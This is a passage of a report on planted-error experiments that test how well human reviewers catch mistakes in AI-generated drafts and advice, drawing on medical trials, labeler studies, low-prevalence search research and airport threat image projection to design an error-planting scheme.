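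The paper's chart of accuracy on wrong answers and the accompanying tests show the same pattern. On wrong answers, people with the AI explanation scored 1.18 standard deviations below people with the full article and 1.78 below people with the retrieved passages. The derived gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points would fit these results if individual scores had standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points, which is believable when each person saw only four or five wrong answers. The derived detection rates assume a share of exactly 30%, but none would change by more than four points if the true share had been 27% or 33%.

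The derived values of d′ are close together, though values calculated from group averages are only rough. The clearest difference is in c, so the AI explanation seems to have made people readier to accept answers without making them much worse at telling right from wrong. The explanations, most of which presumably argued for the answer, may instead have made both right and wrong answers look better. Either effect would raise c, and the data don't show which one occurred.

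Irons and colleagues treat an acceptance rate of about 70% as appropriate because 70% of the answers were right. The group with the full article came very close to that rate, but the derived figures indicate that it accepted a quarter of the wrong answers and rejected a similar number of right ones. The group with retrieved passages accepted significantly fewer than 70% of the answers and caught the most errors. An acceptance rate that matches the share of right answers is therefore poor evidence that people accepted the right ones.

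Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on how common errors are. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and the derived rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been about 90% with the full article, 84% with retrieved passages and 95% with the AI explanation, even though the group with the AI explanation missed the most errors.

Participants trusted all three aids about equally (5.7, 5.5 and 5.7 out of 7), and their trust in the aid had no clear relation to how many answers they accepted. Their trust in the other AI, which had given the answers, rose with the AI explanation and correlated with acceptance (0.57). Survey questions about the explanations alone would have missed this.

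The figures may not apply directly to professionals. The participants were lay people with little at stake, and Irons and colleagues suggest that motivated data curators might be less inclined to accept an AI's explanation. The answers were short, at most a list or a one-sentence finding, and participants marked each with a tick or a cross. They didn't edit the answers, so the experiment has no correction rate. The researchers also excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the aid, so the results only cover cases where participants made some use of it.

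For simple answers, such as a location, accuracy did not depend on which aid people had, but for lists and summaries, people with the AI explanation were less accurate than people with the full article. This analysis was exploratory, but an analyst's summary is closer to the lists and summaries than to the simple answers.

### Small samples and related errors

Four or five errors per person are enough to compare groups of 54, but not to grade an individual. Suppose a reviewer catches none of four planted errors. Their observed detection rate is 0%, but a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run would still miss four in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.4⁴ = 0.026). The exact 95% interval for the true rate therefore runs from 0 to about 60%:

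upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/4) = 0.60

If a reviewer caught none of ten planted errors, the upper limit on their true catch rate would be 31%, and if they caught none of twenty, it would be 17%. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere between 36% and 81%. An organisation that plants four errors a year in each analyst's work will learn something about its analysts as a group, but the scores will be too imprecise to use in individual appraisals.

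Pooling helps less than the total suggests. Thirty reviewers with four errors each produce 120 results, but these are not independent. An analyst who opens a report to check the date may see the right unit on the same page. A tired analyst may miss all four errors, and one who has just found an error may read the rest more closely. If each reviewer has k errors and the correlation between one reviewer's results is r, the data are worth roughly this many independent results:

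total results ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With a correlation of 0.3, the 120 results provide about as much information as 63 independent results, so the margin of error around a detection rate of 60% grows from about 9 percentage points to 12.

The planted errors are a sample too. If all 30 reviewers see the same four errors and one is very easy to catch, everyone's score will be higher. Testing another 300 people on those errors would not show how well they catch others. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgements on only 19 tasks, so they treated judgements on the same task as related when calculating their margins of error. For the same number of reviews, it is usually better to plant many different errors across many documents than to show everyone the same few.

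### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors remain in a set of drafts. The method comes from software testing, where H. D. Mills suggested it for bugs, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. The method adapts a way of counting fish, in which biologists tag some fish, release them and see what share of the next catch has tags.

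Suppose an experimenter plants S errors, and reviewers find s of these along with n natural errors. The planted errors give a detection rate of s/S. If reviewers find natural errors at the same rate, then:

total natural errors ≈ n × S ÷ s

For example, an experimenter plants 10 errors in a batch of summaries, and the reviewers find 6 of those and 9 natural errors. The estimated total is 9 × 10 ÷ 6 = 15 natural errors, so the reviewers missed about 6. Somebody has to check each of the 9 against the sources, because false alarms would inflate the estimate.

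Small numbers make the estimate unstable. The 1977 report gives an example of a program with 80 natural bugs and 20 planted ones, in which a tester finds 25 bugs. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the formula correctly estimates 80 natural bugs. If 4 are planted, the estimate is 105, and if 6 are planted, it is 63. When a tester finds no planted bugs, the formula divides by zero, so the report offers a version that adds one to each count.

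Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, later showed how to calculate correct confidence limits. For the batch of summaries, the detection rate alone gives a rough range. Finding 6 of 10 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate between 26% and 88%, which would put the number of natural errors between 10 and 34.

A bigger sample would narrow this range but would not help if natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the batch contains 30 natural errors instead of 15, and 21 remain instead of 6.

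There is good reason to doubt that the two kinds are equally hard to find in AI drafts. At the same invented detection rates (90% for fabrications, but much lower for omissions), reviewers of 100 GPT-5.1 ward-round records would find about 108 of the 231 natural errors. If the experimenter had planted only fabrications, the formula would give 108 ÷ 0.9 = 120 errors in total, so about 12 would seem to remain when there were really 123.

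The 1977 report discusses sorting errors into categories of difficulty and making a separate estimate for each as a remedy. If all three types were planted in the ward-round records, the estimates would be 24 fabrications, 62 inaccuracies and 145 omissions, which add up to the right total. This works only if the planted omissions are as hard to find as the natural ones. To test that, experts can audit a sample of the drafts for natural errors and calculate the reviewers' detection rate for those errors. If it differs much from the rate for planted errors of the same type, the experimenter should use the rate for natural errors.

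A variant of this method estimates the total number of errors without planting any. Two reviewers check the same drafts separately, and the estimate is the number of errors one found times the number the other found, divided by the number both found. If they find 12 and 10 errors with 6 in common, the estimate is 20. This assumes that the reviewers' results are independent. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) calls this assumption a simplification and tries to correct for it. Two reviewers will often catch the same wrong dates and miss the same omissions, which makes the estimate too low. If they look for different things, the estimate will tend to be too high.

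### Overreliance or inability

A missed error is overreliance only if the reviewer had the means to find it. In the CSIRO experiment, people with the AI explanation could not open the article, so when the explanation made a wrong answer convincing, they had nothing else to check it against. Irons and colleagues call the result inappropriate reliance, but some of the misses may have been due to a lack of evidence. People with the full article could check the answers, and by the derived figures they still missed about a quarter of the errors.

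One way to separate the two is to give another group of reviewers the same draft and sources, but point them to each altered passage and ask them to check it. The experimenter must also point them to some correct passages, so that being asked to check a passage doesn't reveal that it contains an error. If these reviewers can't find an error either, it is too hard to find or the sources are inadequate.

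Another group can review the same text under a different label, for example as a junior colleague's work. In an invented example, reviewers catch 45% of the errors when they believe an AI wrote the draft, 60% when they believe a colleague wrote it, and 85% when the experimenter directs them to the passage. About 15% of the errors were therefore ones they couldn't catch even when directed to the passage. They could have caught another 40% but missed them in the AI draft. Of these 40 percentage points, 15 depend on the belief that an AI wrote the draft, and reviewers would have missed the other 25 in a colleague's draft too. The experimenter should also compare false alarms, since the label may only change how suspicious reviewers are.

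Published studies have mostly used other comparisons. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on AI advice and lists conventional search, people's ordinary resources and a version without a warning as typical baselines. These baselines can show whether the AI or the warning made a difference, but not whether people would have missed the same errors in a human's draft.

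Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and observe that most studies measure only reliance. An analyst may doubt the word "confirmed" but have no time to check it, or may open the right report and overlook "possible". Both would count as misses. Logging which reports the analyst opened and asking afterwards what they doubted would help distinguish the two.

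For omissions, the most useful control is a group that works without AI. Suppose nine in ten analysts mention the dissent when they write their own summary of the ten reports, but only four in ten add it when they review an AI draft that leaves it out. Then the draft probably led reviewers to miss something they would otherwise have included. If only four in ten mention it without AI, the draft did no harm in this respect, however bad the detection rate looks. Both groups should have the same amount of time, or the experimenter should report how long each took, because people who write from scratch have to read the reports and reviewers may not.

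## What planted-error experiments have found

Experimenters have planted errors in summaries, draft reports, writing plans, extracted figures and diagnostic advice. Three of the experiments below gave people longer AI-style texts to review. Only one of those, a small radiology study, had people edit a draft and sign the result. The later medical trials have tested diagnostic advice, which a doctor can follow or ignore but doesn't turn into a document.

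### Summaries and draft reports

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a study from OpenAI, tested whether a language model could help people judge a model's work. Labelers (people who write and rate training data) summarised one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. Each wrote an honest summary, then a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and recorded the flaw. Other labelers, who had not seen the text before, listed everything wrong with the summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt with a click.

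Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those shown the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the true gain could be from about 4 to 32 points. The labelers had no time limit, but they were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, and the texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Some may have missed a flaw because they never reached the passage that revealed it.

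The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of those from unassisted labelers and 71% of those from assisted ones, so assistance hardly changed the share that were invalid. But assisted labelers made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4. Labelers also relied heavily on the model helping them, rewording only 15% of the criticisms they adopted from it.

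Most of the model's criticisms were about something the summary should have covered. In one example from the training data, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the model criticized it for not mentioning that the setting was a video game. Assistance increased this kind of criticism the most, but the increase includes criticisms of honest summaries as well as misleading ones, so it isn't a detection rate for planted omissions.

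The experiment's main weakness as a test of reliance is that labelers listed flaws but didn't correct them. The model is also long out of date. Current AI reviewers are much more capable, but someone still has to sort their good criticisms from their bad ones, as in Litvak's test.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, studied a task closer to ordinary work. One qualified radiologist and two trainees each reported on 20 chest CT scans, editing an AI draft for half of them and a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half. GPT-4 had made the drafts by adding the findings of the original reports to the template. In half of the cases, it also introduced one to three errors, such as adding a false abnormality or omitting a real one.

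The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An experienced radiologist who checked the signed reports found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with the draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues conclude that the drafts saved time without reducing accuracy.

The sample is too small to support the conclusion about accuracy. The averages imply about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. Even if every error were independent, these counts would be compatible with anything from 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more. The time saving also varied between readers, with one reader's median falling by more than five minutes and the other two falling by 42 and 25 seconds.

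The radiologist who checked the reports counted all significant errors, including any the readers had introduced, so the result doesn't measure how often readers caught the planted ones. The template was also an odd comparison because it describes everything as normal, so readers had to correct a sentence for each abnormality in the scan. A draft that already contained most of the right findings left less to correct, even with a planted error.

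One feature of the software may have affected which errors the readers noticed. It highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not the finding was real. An invented nodule would have stood out, but a missed nodule would have left only an unmarked sentence about normal lungs. Acosta and colleagues call for a larger trial with real AI drafts. (Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.)

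### Prompts to stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step in a piece of software that makes users think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 214 people in the UK and the US, who reviewed AI work on five writing tasks. For each task, people saw the source material, a plan of the steps that the AI proposed to take, and a draft that followed the plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft:

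- an inappropriate step in an analysis of product reviews
- a missing step in a reorganisation of city council minutes
- irrelevant steps in a summary of a news article

One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it. A second group had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

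People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment is some evidence that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but much weaker evidence that either works better than no question.

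A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for people's traits, put the share of correct judgements at 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if question. This is exactly the reverse of the order in the unadjusted results. The effect of the tasks also reversed, with people doing better on the faulty drafts in the adjusted results instead of worse. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, in which case the assumptions question would come out best in both analyses. But Ghosh and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent and don't explain the reversal, so it would be unwise to adopt the assumptions question based on this experiment.

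Interviews with another 12 people suggest how such questions might help. Both questions often sent people back to the source material, including some who had barely looked at it before. If this is why they help, requiring reviewers to open the sources might work as well, but the experiment didn't test that.

People's opinions were a poor guide to which questions worked. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the group that answered both did not do significantly better than any other group. The main weakness for this report is that the planted errors were mistakes in how the AI approached the task. Noticing that a plan lacks a step is quite different from noticing that a shipment date is wrong. Each type of error also appeared in only one task, so the results can't show which type was hardest to catch.

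### Attitudes to AI and experience of its errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked at whether people's attitudes to AI predict how many errors they catch. They showed 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the workers had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, modelling the errors on mistakes that language models had made in the same task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

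At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes missed fewer errors and made more correct judgements overall, although they also rejected more figures that were right. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did.

More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject figures. Sceptics might not be the better reviewers if errors were rare. Scepticism may therefore have changed the workers' response bias more than their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones.

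The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so people who dislike AI may differ from others in ways that affect how they check a table. More than half of the workers never took the survey, and their results resembled those of the people who liked AI more. This suggests that a typical group of online reviewers may be less sceptical than the best performers in this experiment.

Beck and colleagues did assign some conditions at random. Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. The effect was small, but it matters for drafts because an editor who rejects something nearly always has to correct it. For example, an analyst who doubts the word "confirmed" must find the right report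 and decide what to write instead. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference.

It also made no clear difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This seems to conflict with the finding by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, that people rely less on a tool after seeing it make more errors. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten diagrams that an AI tool had drawn from written instructions. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the diagrams were wrong, and the errors were in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

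The participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average offer was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average offers after errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and hard ones ($0.25) did not differ significantly, although Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more.

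The offers changed less than the tool's record did. If people cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, they would have offered up to $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. They may have offered less because they had to write the instructions themselves in this phase and weren't sure they could do it well.

The results most likely differ because Anthis and colleagues told people how often the tool had failed, whereas the workers checking emissions had to work out which figures were wrong. Someone who accepts three wrong figures has no reason to become suspicious. The two experiments also measured different behaviour. People who pay less for a tool use it less, but they could do so without checking its output any more carefully. The main weakness of the diagram experiment as evidence about drafts is that nobody had to find an error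 in the second phase.

### Errors in diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers gave 22 of the doctors error-free recommendations and gave the other 22 a set in which three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

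Doctors with the error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

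The average probably understates the harm in the cases that contained errors, because it covers all six cases and only three had an error. If the other three were unaffected, the adjusted loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The trial's main weakness is that every doctor had access to AI advice. It compares good advice with bad advice, so the gap in scores combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Suppose doctors would score 85% on the altered cases with good advice, 57% with bad advice and 70% with none (the 70% is invented). Then 13 points of the 28-point gap would be harm from the bad advice, and the other 15 would be the lost benefit. A third group without AI could have separated the two effects.

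Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in a similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their 72 doctors, who had been trained in AI, also diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

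Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. An average score can't show whether they caught more errors, made better use of the correct recommendations, or both. The warnings also gave them a second opinion on each case, so the trial tests how well doctors use a hint. It doesn't test whether a general reminder to be careful would help.

Planted errors may make such warnings look more useful than they are. If researchers change a sound recommendation into a wrong one, other models are likely to disagree with it. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, models trained on similar data may make the same one and rate the answer as accurate. Testing the warnings on natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

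### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people reviewed | Planted errors | Main result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Summaries, without editing them | Usually one in each misleading summary | Planted flaws found |
| Acosta and colleagues | Draft reports, which they edited | One to three in half of the drafts | Errors in signed reports |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Plans and drafts, without editing them | One in each of three plans out of five | Faulty work accepted |
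| Beck and colleagues | Single figures | Four of the seven scored figures | Right and wrong figures accepted |
| Anthis and colleagues | Finished diagrams | One, three or five in ten diagrams | Price offered for later use |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Diagnostic advice | Three of six cases | Quality of diagnosis |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnostic advice | Three of six cases | Quality of diagnosis |

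An average of these results would be meaningless because the experiments measured different failures, such as a labeler not mentioning a flaw in a summary, a radiologist signing a report with an error, or a doctor losing marks for diagnostic reasoning. It is more useful to compare groups within each experiment to see which conditions changed the result.

In the emissions experiment, workers caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits in a figure, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's rules about which emissions count. The same people checked for all three types under the same conditions, so the gap is informative even though each type appeared in only a few tables.

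The 31% may not be a clear case of overreliance, even though the workers had the table and the rules in front of them. In another table, the figure for the company BlackBerry was correct, but 79% of workers rejected it, which they wouldn't have done if they were simply deferring to the AI. Recognising that the figure was correct required knowledge of two ways to account for emissions from electricity. Many of the workers probably didn't understand the rules well enough to judge whether a figure was right or wrong.

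Having the source is therefore less useful to people who can't interpret it. How it helps also depends on the task. An analyst can find a shipment's correct date in one of the ten reports, but a doctor has to work out a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the case description. It is harder to tell whether a doctor who follows wrong advice could have done better.

Access to sources may also explain why AI explanations do harm in some experiments and not in others. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw an explanation in place of the article accepted many more wrong answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists, who could see the patients' scans, to diagnose 20 cases, some with no AI and others with advice from GPT-4. They left the model's own errors in place. Radiologists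 who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a model's wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases when it came with a step-by-step explanation, and in 25% to 31% when it came with little or no explanation. These figures don't clearly support the paper's suggestion that the explanations helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice far more often, in 63% to 80% of cases, when the model listed five possible diagnoses and put a wrong one first. Even this difference is uncertain, because the model made different mistakes in each format, getting between four and seven of 20 diagnoses wrong.

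Experts catch more planted errors than novices do, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, which may have made the radiologists more willing to follow the later ones.

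Training in AI may help too, but the Pakistan trial can't show how much, because all of its doctors had 20 hours of training. That was not enough to prevent the loss.

These experiments provide little good evidence about how time affects error detection, because none of them gave some people more time than others. Workers who spent longer on the emissions tables missed fewer errors and raised more false alarms, but they may also have been more careful people. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the workers spent about a minute on each table. The OpenAI labelers had no time limit and still missed most of the planted flaws when they worked alone, possibly because they were told to read no more than necessary.

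The order in which people see things may matter more for drafts than for advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A doctor can make a diagnosis before consulting the AI, but someone editing a draft normally sees the AI's version first. An analyst could read the ten reports and note the main points before opening the summary. That might make the missing dissent easier to notice, but it would use up much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

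## Planting test errors in real work

Participants in these experiments knew they were being tested, so they may have checked more carefully than usual. They also knew that no patient or client depended on the result, which may have made them less careful. They saw far more errors than most reviewers do. In several experiments, about half the items were wrong, compared with fewer than 2% of the sentences in Asgari and colleagues' consultation notes. In *EduPanel* (2026), a laboratory test of AI ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of the ratings that experts saw were planted errors. The experts caught 44% of them and rejected 10% of the correct ratings. Both figures could be quite different where one rating in a hundred is wrong.

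### When errors are rare

People who search images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures somewhat like baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 displays of 3 to 18 photographs of objects for a tool. A tool was present in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays, depending on the block. The participants who could reverse an answer did so almost only to correct misses.

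| Experiment | Misses when half of the images had a target | Misses when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | 30% (1% had a target) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no correction key | 10% | 31% (2% had a target) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, correction key | 4% | 10% (2% had a target) |
| Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), mammograms | 12% | 30% (about 1% had a target) |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% even with the key, so the experiment, with only ten people in each group, can't rule out that a smaller effect remained. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their participants took less than three seconds.

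*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

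The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. The clinic figure also comes from one reading of each of 50 cancers, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 18% to 45%. But the gap matters, whatever its cause, to anyone who wants to use a laboratory detection rate at work.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one (c rose, in signal detection theory), but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other things (d′ hardly changed). The average shift in c was 1.8 standard deviations, which is probably an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

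The evidence for reading text is much weaker. The meta-analysis covers medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, but the letter tasks, such as finding a T among Ls, don't involve reading. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* adds driving hazards to the list. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the effect to AI output, arguing that checking can become more burdensome as AI improves because people miss rare errors disproportionately. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it on people reading drafts.

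It's also unclear what "rare" would mean in a draft. Few sentences in the consultation notes contained hallucinations, but there was one hallucination for every two or three notes. A reviewer might therefore expect errors almost never or regularly, depending on whether they count by sentence or by note.

Even if the effect holds for text, rarer errors are still better. At the miss rates in the mammogram study, readers would miss 6 cancers per 100 mammograms if half had cancer, and 0.3 per 100 if 1% did. But the effect is a reason not to assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors after the model improves.

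### How airports test their screeners

Many airports measure detection during real work with threat image projection, in which software adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which predates airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works for cabin baggage:

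1. The system takes an image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and merges it into the image of a passenger's bag at a random position. Airports do this to 1% to 4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If the screener doesn't respond in time, a message reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.
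4. After catching a fictional item, the screener examines the bag again without it. If the alarm was not a test, staff inspect the bag further.
5. The system logs a hit or a miss. In the EU, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training.

Buser and colleagues checked whether screeners' hit rates on projected threats were related to their results on covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. The data covered four years at one European airport, with 1.2 million projected threats and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests on average. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of passing, equivalent to a pass rate of about 85% instead of 79%.

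The scores are therefore informative, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find, because hit rates were higher for projected threats than in the covert tests. An earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

Some projected threats are probably too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. Of these, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag.

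Easy tests also make it hard to tell screeners apart. Hofer and Schwaninger split screeners' cabin baggage results in two and found correlations of at most 0.58 between the parts, probably because nearly everyone scored highly. With harder tests for checked baggage, the correlation between results from odd and even days exceeded 0.9 after six months.

Airports also hope that projected threats will counteract the low-prevalence effect, but the evidence is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered test targets helped,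 but the benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared in the tests. Planting wrong dates in drafts might therefore make reviewers better at catching wrong dates without helping them notice a missing report.

### What the scheme would need for AI drafts

A screener who misses a fictional gun lets nothing dangerous through, because the gun was never in the bag. But a planted error is actually in the draft, so if an experimenter changes 40 kilometres to 40 miles in a summary that an analyst will use, the false distance could reach a decision-maker.

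The organisation would need to keep a register of planted errors and hide it from reviewers. The register should give each error's place, type and severity, as well as the original claim, so that someone can restore it. At least two people should have access, in case one is away on the day of release. They should also approve each error before anyone plants it. Similarly, the UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the image library approved for use in British airports.

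The publishing system must then block the document until someone confirms that every planted error is gone. Searching for the altered words can miss an error, because an analyst who believes the planted "40 miles" may convert it to "about 64 kilometres". They may also have built an argument on it. Someone with the register therefore has to compare the final text with the original claim, and the reviewer has to reread whatever depended on the error. Until then, nobody should be able to forward the draft or copy from it, because the block covers only one document.

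Reviewers should learn about the planted errors, including those they missed, as soon as they submit the review. One reason not to give feedback on every sentence is that Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned after each image whether they were right, perhaps because being told repeatedly that nothing was there led them to expect nothing. Revealing only the planted errors avoids this.

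The severity of planted errors needs an upper limit. On a scale like Zhu and colleagues', an organisation might plant only errors near the bottom. It shouldn't plant a wrong drug dose or a false accusation against a named person in a real document. With this limit, the detection rate is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch serious errors, which they may catch more or less often than minor ones.

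Reviewers should know that the programme exists, but not which drafts contain planted errors. The radiologists in the Boston study gave written consent, and the airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the system monitored them. Whoever approves the final document should also know about the programme, since their name may be on it.

A safer design puts the errors into documents that nobody will use. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms fictitious names and patient numbers and blocked them from official reports. Some checked-baggage systems show images of whole bags that aren't in the queue. An organisation could give analysts an invented set of ten reports, with an AI summary of them, among their usual assignments. It could then test serious errors too, and use summaries without any errors to measure the false alarm rate properly. That rate is hard to measure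 in cabin baggage systems, because an alarm on an ordinary bag may be correct, and in real drafts, because they contain natural errors.

The disadvantages are the effort of writing believable reports and the time reviewers spend on them. The method would work better for routine notes than for intelligence analysis, where an analyst who knows a subject well might notice that the reports are invented.

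### How many errors to plant

For a 95% margin of error of ten percentage points, the number of planted errors is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.10²

Here p is the detection rate. The team needs 62 planted errors if p is 80%, 93 if it is 60%, and 97 if it is 50%, which is the worst case. Since nobody knows the rate beforehand, 97 is the safe choice.

This assumes one error per document, spread evenly over the team. If each document has two errors, and a reviewer's results on the two have a correlation of 0.3, the team needs about 125 errors in 63 documents. To measure a change between two periods to within ten points, the team needs 193 errors in each period, again with one per document.

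Suppose ten reviewers each check five drafts a day, and the organisation plants an error in 3% of drafts, roughly the rate at the European airport. Planting 97 errors would take about 3,200 drafts, or 13 weeks. Measuring a separate rate for each of the six error types would take six times as long, about a year and a half. The organisation may well have changed its model by then, so planting only the two or three types that matter most would be more practical.

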